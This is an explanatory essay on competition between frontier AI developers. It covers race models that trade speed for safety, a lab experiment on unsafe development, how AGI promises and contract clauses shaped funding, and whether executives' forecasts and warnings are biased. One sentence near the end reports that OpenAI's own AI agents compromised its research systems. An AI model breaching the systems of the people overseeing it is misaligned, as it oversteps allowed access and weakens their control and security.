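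Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does it. Dziuda says in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the research, that they do so because "other firms are racing." An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the first company to build AGI gains 100 points if all goes well, but there is a 25 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 400 points, because its owners and staff suffer along with everybody else and limited liability doesn't protect them. Building AGI is then worth 75 − 100 = −25 points on average. If a rival builds it first, with the same risk, the company's expected result is −100. Every company would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather do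 it itself.

The effect of investment on safety also depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. In this model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because a company with few rivals can put more resources into both safety and speed, but more likely to when there are more. So a $10 billion investment in an existing developer could make AGI safer in an industry with few competitors and more dangerous in a crowded one. Using the $10 billion to start a new developer instead would add a competitor.

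It is hard to say whether the industry in 2026 has crossed the line where reaching AGI stops being a good bet for the company that does it. Where that line falls depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny would put five developers comfortably below the line, but someone who thinks it is 25 percent might not. The companies' behavior can't settle the question, because in the model they race either way.

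The model also treats a company's resources as given, but real developers have to raise them. Part of the money Google has promised Anthropic depends on Anthropic's revenue growth. If faster companies attract more investment, the prospect of new money may push a company to move faster before anyone decides how to spend it. The favorable result for small numbers of companies would then be weaker than it looks.

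One of the three researchers had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two players, and each additional player makes the group less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, however differently they value the prize, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last.

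Going from one company to two is therefore dangerous in both models, while going from three to six is worse in one and better in the other. A regulator who broke up or merged AI companies to improve safety would be guessing at details of the race that nobody has measured.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

A company in a race has two reasons to go too fast. It might win the prize, and it bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. The second reason, an externality, also applies to a developer without rivals. Gan (2026) tries to measure each in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

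His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up each month, so a slower developer knows more about how to control its AI when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. If no catastrophe occurs, one winner gets half of the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning, but even one that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins only 55 percent of the time.

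Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, at the level that is best for them jointly:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm its speed adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
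| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap is so large because a racing developer will wait only if doing so greatly reduces the risk. In the model, a month's delay lowers its expected payoff by 2.75 percent: 0.25 percent from discounting and 2.5 percent from worse odds of winning. A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but the developer counts only its own loss, a third of the total. So it will wait a month only if waiting lowers the total risk by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, because all three companies wait together, no company's odds of winning get worse, and all three losses count.

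The share of the gap that comes from the contest depends on which of the two causes is removed first, the contest or the harm that developers ignore. If speed stops affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. But if each developer first has to count all the harm it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent. The causes multiply each other because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives three times as much relative weight to any private reason to hurry, including the prize.

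Gan assumed that developers would race for 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taking both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers would put half of their compute into capability research. He then worked out how strongly the contest must reward speed to produce that behavior. He concluded that if developers do go that fast despite that much danger, impatience and disregard for harm can't fully explain it, so the prize must matter a great deal.

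Gan treats a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed as a cautious lower case, in which a common rule would reduce the chance to 3.8 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if one removes it first, 20 percent if one removes it second, and 44 percent on average. The method stops working when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because developers with no prize to win would still choose to go at least as fast as he assumed. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, so a reader who shares the typical researcher's view can't use this model to blame the contest. Harm that falls on others would still be a reason for companies to go too fast.

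Other simplifications make the common rule look better than a real one would. Developers in the model get nothing from serving customers, so they lose no sales when they stop improving their AI systems. The best common rule is close to a total halt for nearly six years, with 6 in every 10,000 chips working on capability. It seems unlikely that shareholders or governments would accept that. A rule limited to a year's delay still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

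Spending more on safety helps much less when nothing limits developers' speed. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing developers moved all their remaining compute from customers to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 percent. It fell to 4 percent when Gan added a common rule on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, covers safety controls but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

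### What one company can achieve by slowing down

If one of Gan's three developers adopts the near-halt alone, its rivals slow down a little, cutting the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

The chance of catastrophe falls by a meaningful 18 points, mostly because one of three sources of danger almost disappears. If the rivals had ignored the careful developer completely, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent. Their response lowers it by only about 4 more points. Meanwhile, the careful developer arrives about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. If no catastrophe followed, its investors could expect only about half as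 much as before, because the other half came from the chance of winning the prize. A smaller sacrifice, cutting research to 10 percent of compute, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 68 percent.

When one developer slows down, its rivals may not follow. In Gan's model, if one developer slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is small. With his numbers, the two effects cancel exactly for small changes, so rivals keep the same speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly should lead them to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But competitors have no reason to believe a company that announces a slower schedule unless breaking the promise would hurt the company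 or be easy to see.

The argument that one company's restraint achieves little thus has some support, but it assumes that the company's only influence is through its own speed. A developer that slowed down might also show that a safety method works or make a law easier to pass, and the model includes neither effect. The argument also isn't a reason against a company supporting limits that would bind everyone. Companies that would lose by slowing down alone can gain from a rule that slows them all, so an executive who spends billions on AGI while asking for regulation isn't necessarily being insincere.

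### When rivals might slow down unaided

In all the models so far, companies choose once and cannot change their choice, but real developers watch each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change their speed at any moment and find that purely selfish companies sometimes hold back.

In this model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company's capability does not exceed the level of safety knowledge. Once it does, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for both companies advancing together at exactly the same rate as safety knowledge.

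Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing at full speed raises a company's profits by 20 percent a year and that a rival at full speed lowers them by 10 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and being ahead of it carries the same risk each year, however far ahead the leader is. There are then two thresholds:

- If both companies race, each company's profits grow 5 percentage points faster than if both pace (half of 20 minus half of 10). When the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 percent, racing pays better even for the two of them together, and they race.
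- If a leader slows to the safe pace while its rival catches up at full speed, it gives up 10 points of growth (half of 20). When the risk is above 10 percent, it would rather do that for a while than race, so an endless all-out race can't last.

Between 5 and 10 percent, the companies could end up either racing or pacing. Both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A leader that slows down gains safety for a short time, then loses its lead and returns to racing. The outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, so a public agreement or a reputation for keeping one's word could make a difference.

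Both thresholds rise in proportion to the growth at stake. If development affected profits five times as strongly, the companies would race at any risk below 25 percent a year, and only a risk above 50 percent would rule out an endless race. Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year. Nobody knows how much of that growth it would have lost by developing more slowly, but companies with so much to lose can be expected to tolerate far more danger before restraining themselves than companies in a mature industry. Impatience also favors racing when the risk rises with the distance from safety, because the risk is greatest later. The high discount rates that many companies use can therefore also do harm in this way.

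The two companies in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about people outside the companies, they would hold back at lower levels of risk.

Self-restraint depends on each company seeing what the other is doing, but developers use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay during which a company's latest capabilities stay hidden. A company that speeds up can then build a lead while its rival still holds back. If the risk is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is high, pacing can last with any delay, but an all-out race also becomes possible again because neither company can see in time that the other has slowed down.

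*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that can stop but never restart. It opens with a public exchange in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the model, companies that see each other perfectly and know each other to be rational eventually stop, because each knows that the other will notice and stop too. Both may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels very slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, though it also tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

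This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowing a rival's capability makes matters worse. But teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. A company that can respond later can use that information to check that the rival is keeping to a slower pace, and threaten to race if it isn't.

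Gan goes further than letting companies see each other's progress and considers having them all publish every finding about capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in his model the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But a company that delayed publication by a few months would gain a few months' lead, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. It would also be strange to ask companies to give up the lead their investors are paying for.

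### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in a race, which none of these models shows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired up people recruited online and had each play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, so the average game had nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

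The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, a player who never does could expect about 109 units in the 10 percent group, 49 in the 60 percent group and 12 in the 90 percent group. Two players who always played safe would get 59 each.

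Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would take fewer risks with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, and that people who like risk in general would choose unsafe development more often. Neither held up. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60 and 90 percent, and a separate test of the players' taste for risk did not predict what they did. (The researchers added the 10 percent group later.)

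Players in every group often chose unsafe development, partly because the rules gave the whole prize to whoever finished even slightly ahead. This made a little risk very profitable, even if constant risk was ruinous. When the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent, a player who made one unsafe move in nine rounds against an always-safe rival would finish half a step ahead and win, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The expected reward would be about 99 units, far more than 59.

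The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. The paper's title comes from a weaker result. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again.

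The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. They also may not be causal, because two players who were both reckless from the start would look as if they were copying each other. Still, earlier experiments give some reason to take the results seriously, because people in tournaments often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes more of the prize.

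These players' situation was very different from an AI developer's. Participants decided alone, within seconds or minutes, and could lose only a small payment, while a developer's executives have months, a board and a safety team, and may end up in court or lose their jobs if they get it wrong. Executives also deal with the same few competitors for years and often know them personally, which should make trust easier to build than between strangers online. But the game also left out some reasons for companies to be more reckless than the players. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and no player had investors waiting for a return.

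The experiment can support the claim that ordinary people who don't especially like risk or believe in AGI act recklessly when a rival does. It can't show that competition made them reckless in the first place, because every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. A version in which some people developed the technology alone and others raced for a prize partly shared with the loser would test the mathematical models' assumptions.

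## What do promises and warnings about AGI do for fundraising?

In the race models, every company knows what the prize is worth. Investors in real AI companies have to rely on forecasts, and many of the best-known forecasts come from the companies that want their money. Once a company has raised money on a forecast, its investors, lenders and staff plan around that forecast, and the company may have to act as though it were true.

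### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists have studied this process in many technologies. Their field starts from the observation that talk about a technology's future changes what people do now, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) sets out its main ideas. Expectations attract "necessary allies" such as investors and help in "building mutually binding obligations and agendas", according to an article that helped establish the field, quoted in *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017).

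Promises raise money in a cycle. A promise attracts money and staff. Funders want something specific in return, so a general promise turns into targets. The developer then has to show progress toward those targets, and if the work takes longer or costs more than expected, the developer needs a new promise to raise more money. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, traced how promises turn into requirements in cases including the worldwide race for high-definition television. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most when a technology has yet to prove its value and still needs funding. That fits AGI better than it fits chatbots, which already have paying customers.

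Nobody in the cycle has to lie. Nerlich points out that "promise" can mean a commitment, as when a person promises to feed the cat, or potential, as when a technology shows promise. A chief executive who says that AGI could cure diseases is describing potential, but fundraising can turn this into a commitment because investors write conditions into contracts.

### One funding round, step by step

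OpenAI raised money explicitly for AGI in March 2025, when its *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion of investment at a valuation of $300 billion. The lead investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, also gave AGI as its reason. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) described OpenAI as the partner closest to AGI, which SoftBank considered a milestone on the way to artificial superintelligence, and said that getting there would take massive computing power. SoftBank also expected OpenAI's growth to raise the value of its own assets.

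The promise of AGI attracted investment. SoftBank and its co-investors were to pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. SoftBank planned to borrow its share of the April payment from Mizuho Bank and other lenders.

To receive the full $40 billion, OpenAI had to change how it divided profits among its investors by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances. If it failed, the second payment would drop to $10 billion and the whole round to $20 billion. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. SoftBank then paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11 percent, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

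By then, OpenAI had made new promises. On the day it completed the restructuring, chief executive Sam Altman said in a livestream that the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported these goals and plans for $1.4 trillion of compute, 35 times as much as the round had raised.

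So OpenAI had to raise more money, and in February 2026 it announced a $110 billion round. SoftBank committed another $30 billion, which would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). To pay for its new commitment, SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a borrower expects to replace with other funding (SoftBank, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026).

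In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the research intern and was making strong progress toward the 2028 goal. Its report, *Research acceleration* (2026), is mostly about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

The events happened in the order the sociologists would predict, but it is less clear that each caused the next. SoftBank's condition was about who gets the profits, and none of its published terms required OpenAI to reach a technical goal by a certain date. When Altman announced the research goals, he said that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them and that the public had an interest in knowing about them. AGI was only part of what investors were buying, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users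 when the round began.

SoftBank's case shows that an investor can come to depend on the promise of AGI as much as the developer does. SoftBank reports changes in the value of its OpenAI stake as its own gains and losses every quarter, and it borrowed from banks to help buy the stake. If other investors stopped believing in AGI, SoftBank would report a loss and still owe the banks. Like the cloud companies that supply Anthropic and own shares in it, SoftBank has reasons not to ask whether the developer it has invested in should slow down.

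### What the term "AGI" has been worth

For years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract terms from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

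OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves a lot open to dispute. For example, it is unclear whether a system outperforms a lawyer if it writes better contracts but can't appear in court. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, which would free it from obligations to Microsoft, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one.

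In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This made the term easier to apply, but the test measured profit rather than capability. A system that could do most people's jobs might fail if competition kept prices low, while a much less capable one might pass by bringing in enough advertising revenue. The test also meant that the clause, which had looked like a way to keep AGI out of investors' hands, would take effect only once OpenAI could afford to pay those investors in full.

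OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process for declaring AGI in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until the panel did so, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process had not changed.

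The terms in force since April 27, 2026 appear to have ended the clause. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would have a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder, an AI news site, also reported that it was gone. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI or explain what happened to the separate rights to research methods.

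Amazon may also have tied part of its investment in OpenAI to AGI. While Amazon was negotiating its part of the February 2026 round, The Information reported that it would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a public offering (Reuters, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, 2026). GeekWire, a technology news site, later examined the signed agreement, which required Amazon to invest the $35 billion if OpenAI filed to go public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The public version of the agreement omits the definition of that event.

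Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause, but the statement doesn't rule out a deal in which OpenAI reaching AGI would trigger a payment. Amazon completed the investment by the end of July 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. That doesn't show whether the deal had an AGI clause either, because Amazon was free to buy the shares early.

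### Are executives' forecasts biased?

If executives exaggerate to raise money, their forecasts should be too fast more often than too slow, and faster than those of equally informed people who aren't raising any. Forecasts of AGI itself are hard to score because nobody agrees on what would count. Narrower forecasts are easier:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, January 2022: even a vastly larger text model would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Too slow: chatbots could answer such questions within about a year |
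| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Too fast for the industry as a whole: Google put its own share at nearly half that October |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
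| Sam Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out new insights would likely arrive in 2026 | Right |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Right, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Altman's June 2025 forecast has held up best. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades, according to Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company who spoke at an event described in *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026).

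OpenAI had more control over the result of its research intern forecast because it could direct compute toward the goal and chose the tests. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Patwardhan said the models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. By OpenAI's count, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition, since interns need supervision, but a stricter judge could have chosen a definition that the models did not meet.

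Of the five forecasts whose dates have passed, two predicted faster progress than occurred, two were right and one predicted slower progress. Five famous forecasts are too few to establish a bias, especially as people tend to remember the boldest ones. Fundraising may have played a role, since both of the fast forecasts came from heads of companies that were raising money, while the slow one came from Yann LeCun, a scientist at Meta, which could pay for AI research out of advertising revenue. But LeCun was also a longtime skeptic of language models, and Meta's finances may have had nothing to do with his forecast. Sales forecasts, which investors care about even more, have also missed in both directions. Anthropic has beaten its targets, while OpenAI has recently fallen short of its own.

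Outsiders have usually expected AGI later than the boldest executives. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave it on average a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and 50 percent by 2031. Academic researchers expected it even later. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, who collectively gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The same year, experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave about a one in four chance that by 2030 AI would outcompete any software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks.

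Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years away, much closer to the Metaculus estimate than to Anthropic's. He has a large professional stake in AGI, but Google funds his laboratory, so it doesn't have to persuade outside investors. His longer timeline is what one would expect if fundraising leads developers to predict AGI sooner, but a comparison of two or three people can't rule out that Hassabis is simply more cautious.

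Outsiders' forecasts haven't been a reliable standard either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament. An executive who ignored them and trusted the company's internal results would have made a better forecast. The gap between executives' and outsiders' forecasts is in the direction fundraising would push it, but some of it probably comes from executives having better information.

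### Are warnings a form of marketing?

AI executives also say that their products could cause a catastrophe, and some critics think these warnings help to sell AI. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He mostly meant academics and journalists who believed companies' claims about their products' power and then described that power as sinister. Later critics applied the idea to the companies' own warnings. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, treats predictions of doom and of paradise as closely related, because both assume enormously capable machines.

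A warning that AI could overthrow governments could help raise money, because software that capable could presumably also do a great deal of paid work. *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism* describes a similar effect for online platforms, where stories that alarm critics look to investors like promises of future returns. Pessimistic accounts of AI have also done well in the media, and Audétat (2022) asks why in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*. Neither study measured whether warnings brought AI developers any money.

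Critics also say that AI companies use warnings to influence regulation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source models, which anybody can download and which strict licensing rules might stop. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking favorable regulation through "fear-mongering".

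But people warned about AI long before there was anything to sell. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was running a startup investment company at the time, so he wasn't disinterested, but he had no AI model to advertise.

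Some of the most prominent warnings come from people who gave up a financial stake in AI or never had much of one. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, is a university professor. They may still care about their reputations or research grants, but the theory that warnings exist to sell products doesn't explain why they give the same warnings as AI companies.

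Warnings are also costly. A company that calls its product dangerous invites regulation and gives nervous customers a reason to wait, and Sacks's attack shows that it can make enemies in government. OpenAI wrote in its September report, while announcing that it had met its goal, that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. It is hard to see why a company would volunteer this purely to please investors. (The risk warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence of anything, because the law requires them.)

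Private messages are better evidence of what executives believe than public statements, because they aren't written to impress the public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should build it first. The email, which came out through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests that Altman's worry was sincere. It also shows how such a worry can become a reason to start a company and compete to build AI.

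Stronger evidence would come from comparing many warnings with what happened next. If the warnings are mainly marketing, executives should warn more when they are raising money and less when a warning would hurt sales, and investors should pay more after hearing one. Executives should also tend to describe distant dangers that make the technology sound impressive, and say little about embarrassing faults in products already on sale. If the warnings are mainly sincere, executives should say the same things in private and support rules that would cost their own companies money. Most of this can be checked, but nobody seems to have done it systematically. The motives may well be mixed, since an executive can believe a warning and also notice that investors like it, and neither motive would make the warning false.

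### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Even sincere warnings could do harm if they distracted people from fake images, biased decisions and other problems that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

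The experiments are good evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed amount of concern to divide up. They are much weaker evidence about institutions with limited time or money. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both research on extinction and research on biased hiring software. The experiments also didn't test the effect of years of such headlines.

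Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. In their view, the vague term creates an illusion that people agree on what they want, hides value judgments about which abilities matter, and lets incentives and luck decide which goals researchers pursue. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. A hospital that wants fewer missed tumors, for example, can say what success is and who would benefit, which is difficult for someone who wants "general intelligence".

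Some researchers take the promises seriously but doubt the schedule. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organizations will determine how soon its effects are felt, because a hospital or a court takes much longer to change than a model takes to train. If they are right, a company could accurately describe what its next model can do and still mislead investors about how soon customers will pay for it.

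Others think the promises are broadly accurate. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and predicted spending on compute that sounded fantastic at the time. Five technology companies have since committed $3 trillion, which makes his spending forecast look prescient. He also started an investment fund based on his forecast, so he profits if other investors come to agree with him. His financial interest is a reason to check his arguments carefully, though it isn't evidence against them.

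### How an accurate promise can still distort decisions

A forecast of AGI can come true partly because investors believed it, so raising money on even an accurate forecast can do harm. Suppose a company predicts AGI in 2028, raises $100 billion on that forecast and delivers on time. Without the money, it might have needed until 2032. Society would then have lost four years to learn more about keeping such systems under control, even though the forecast was right.

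A promise can also set a deadline for only one part of the work. OpenAI has a date for its automated researcher, March 2028, but none for knowing how to control it. The company says it can't assume safety research will keep pace, and it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. A manager dividing scarce chips between two teams may still favor the one whose deadline everybody knows, even if she believes the company's warnings.

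A contract like Amazon's agreement with OpenAI could make this worse. Amazon's obligation to invest the remaining $35 billion would have expired on December 31, 2028. Suppose the undisclosed milestone was technical, and OpenAI was ready to declare it that December, but its safety team asked for another month of tests. Waiting would have released Amazon from its obligation. OpenAI would have kept the shares it was going to sell, so it would not have been $35 billion poorer, but it might have needed the money badly if it was short of cash. Amazon removed that deadline by paying early.

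In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release, even though its research intern was due within weeks. The two-week pause was meant to give it time to secure its research systems, which its own AI agents had compromised. OpenAI still announced the intern on time, so the episode shows that it would accept a short delay, but not what it would do if safety required missing the date.

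## Does a financial stake change what people believe about risk?

An executive choosing between a deadline and another month of tests acts on her own estimate of the danger, which her shares may have lowered without her noticing. Experimenters can produce this kind of motivated reasoning quite easily. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which people forecast a price after learning whether they would buy or sell at that price. They earned money for accuracy, but their forecasts still varied with what they stood to gain. Selection can't explain this, because Mayraz assigned the roles.

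Bénabou's model shows why a company may not correct such errors, even with thousands of employees who could notice a warning that others have explained away.

### When denial spreads

The people in the model work on a joint project and all hear the same news about whether it is sound. If the news is bad, each can accept it and stop work, or explain it away and carry on. Carrying on wastes effort and adds to the losses. But people enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from dread, so denial makes them feel better until the truth comes out.

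Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound project would leave each worker 10 points better off. If the project is flawed and everybody carries on, each worker loses 10 points, 2.5 through her own work and 7.5 through her colleagues'. Carrying on also costs her 1 point of effort. Denying bad news therefore costs her 3.5 points. Each point of difference in what she expects is worth 0.3 points to her in hope or dread, so the comfort she gets from denial depends on what her colleagues do:

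| Her colleagues | What she expects if she accepts the news | What she expects if she denies it | Comfort from denial | Cost of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the news | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Deny the news | −7.5 | 8 | 4.65 | 3.5 |

(The 8 is lower than 10 because she knows that people in her company explain away bad news, so she is only 90 percent confident that the project is sound.)

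Given the same evidence, the same worker faces the facts in one company and denies them in the other. Her colleagues' denial makes the truth more painful for her, because they will go on doing damage that she can't stop. She isn't copying them or assuming that they know something she doesn't. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

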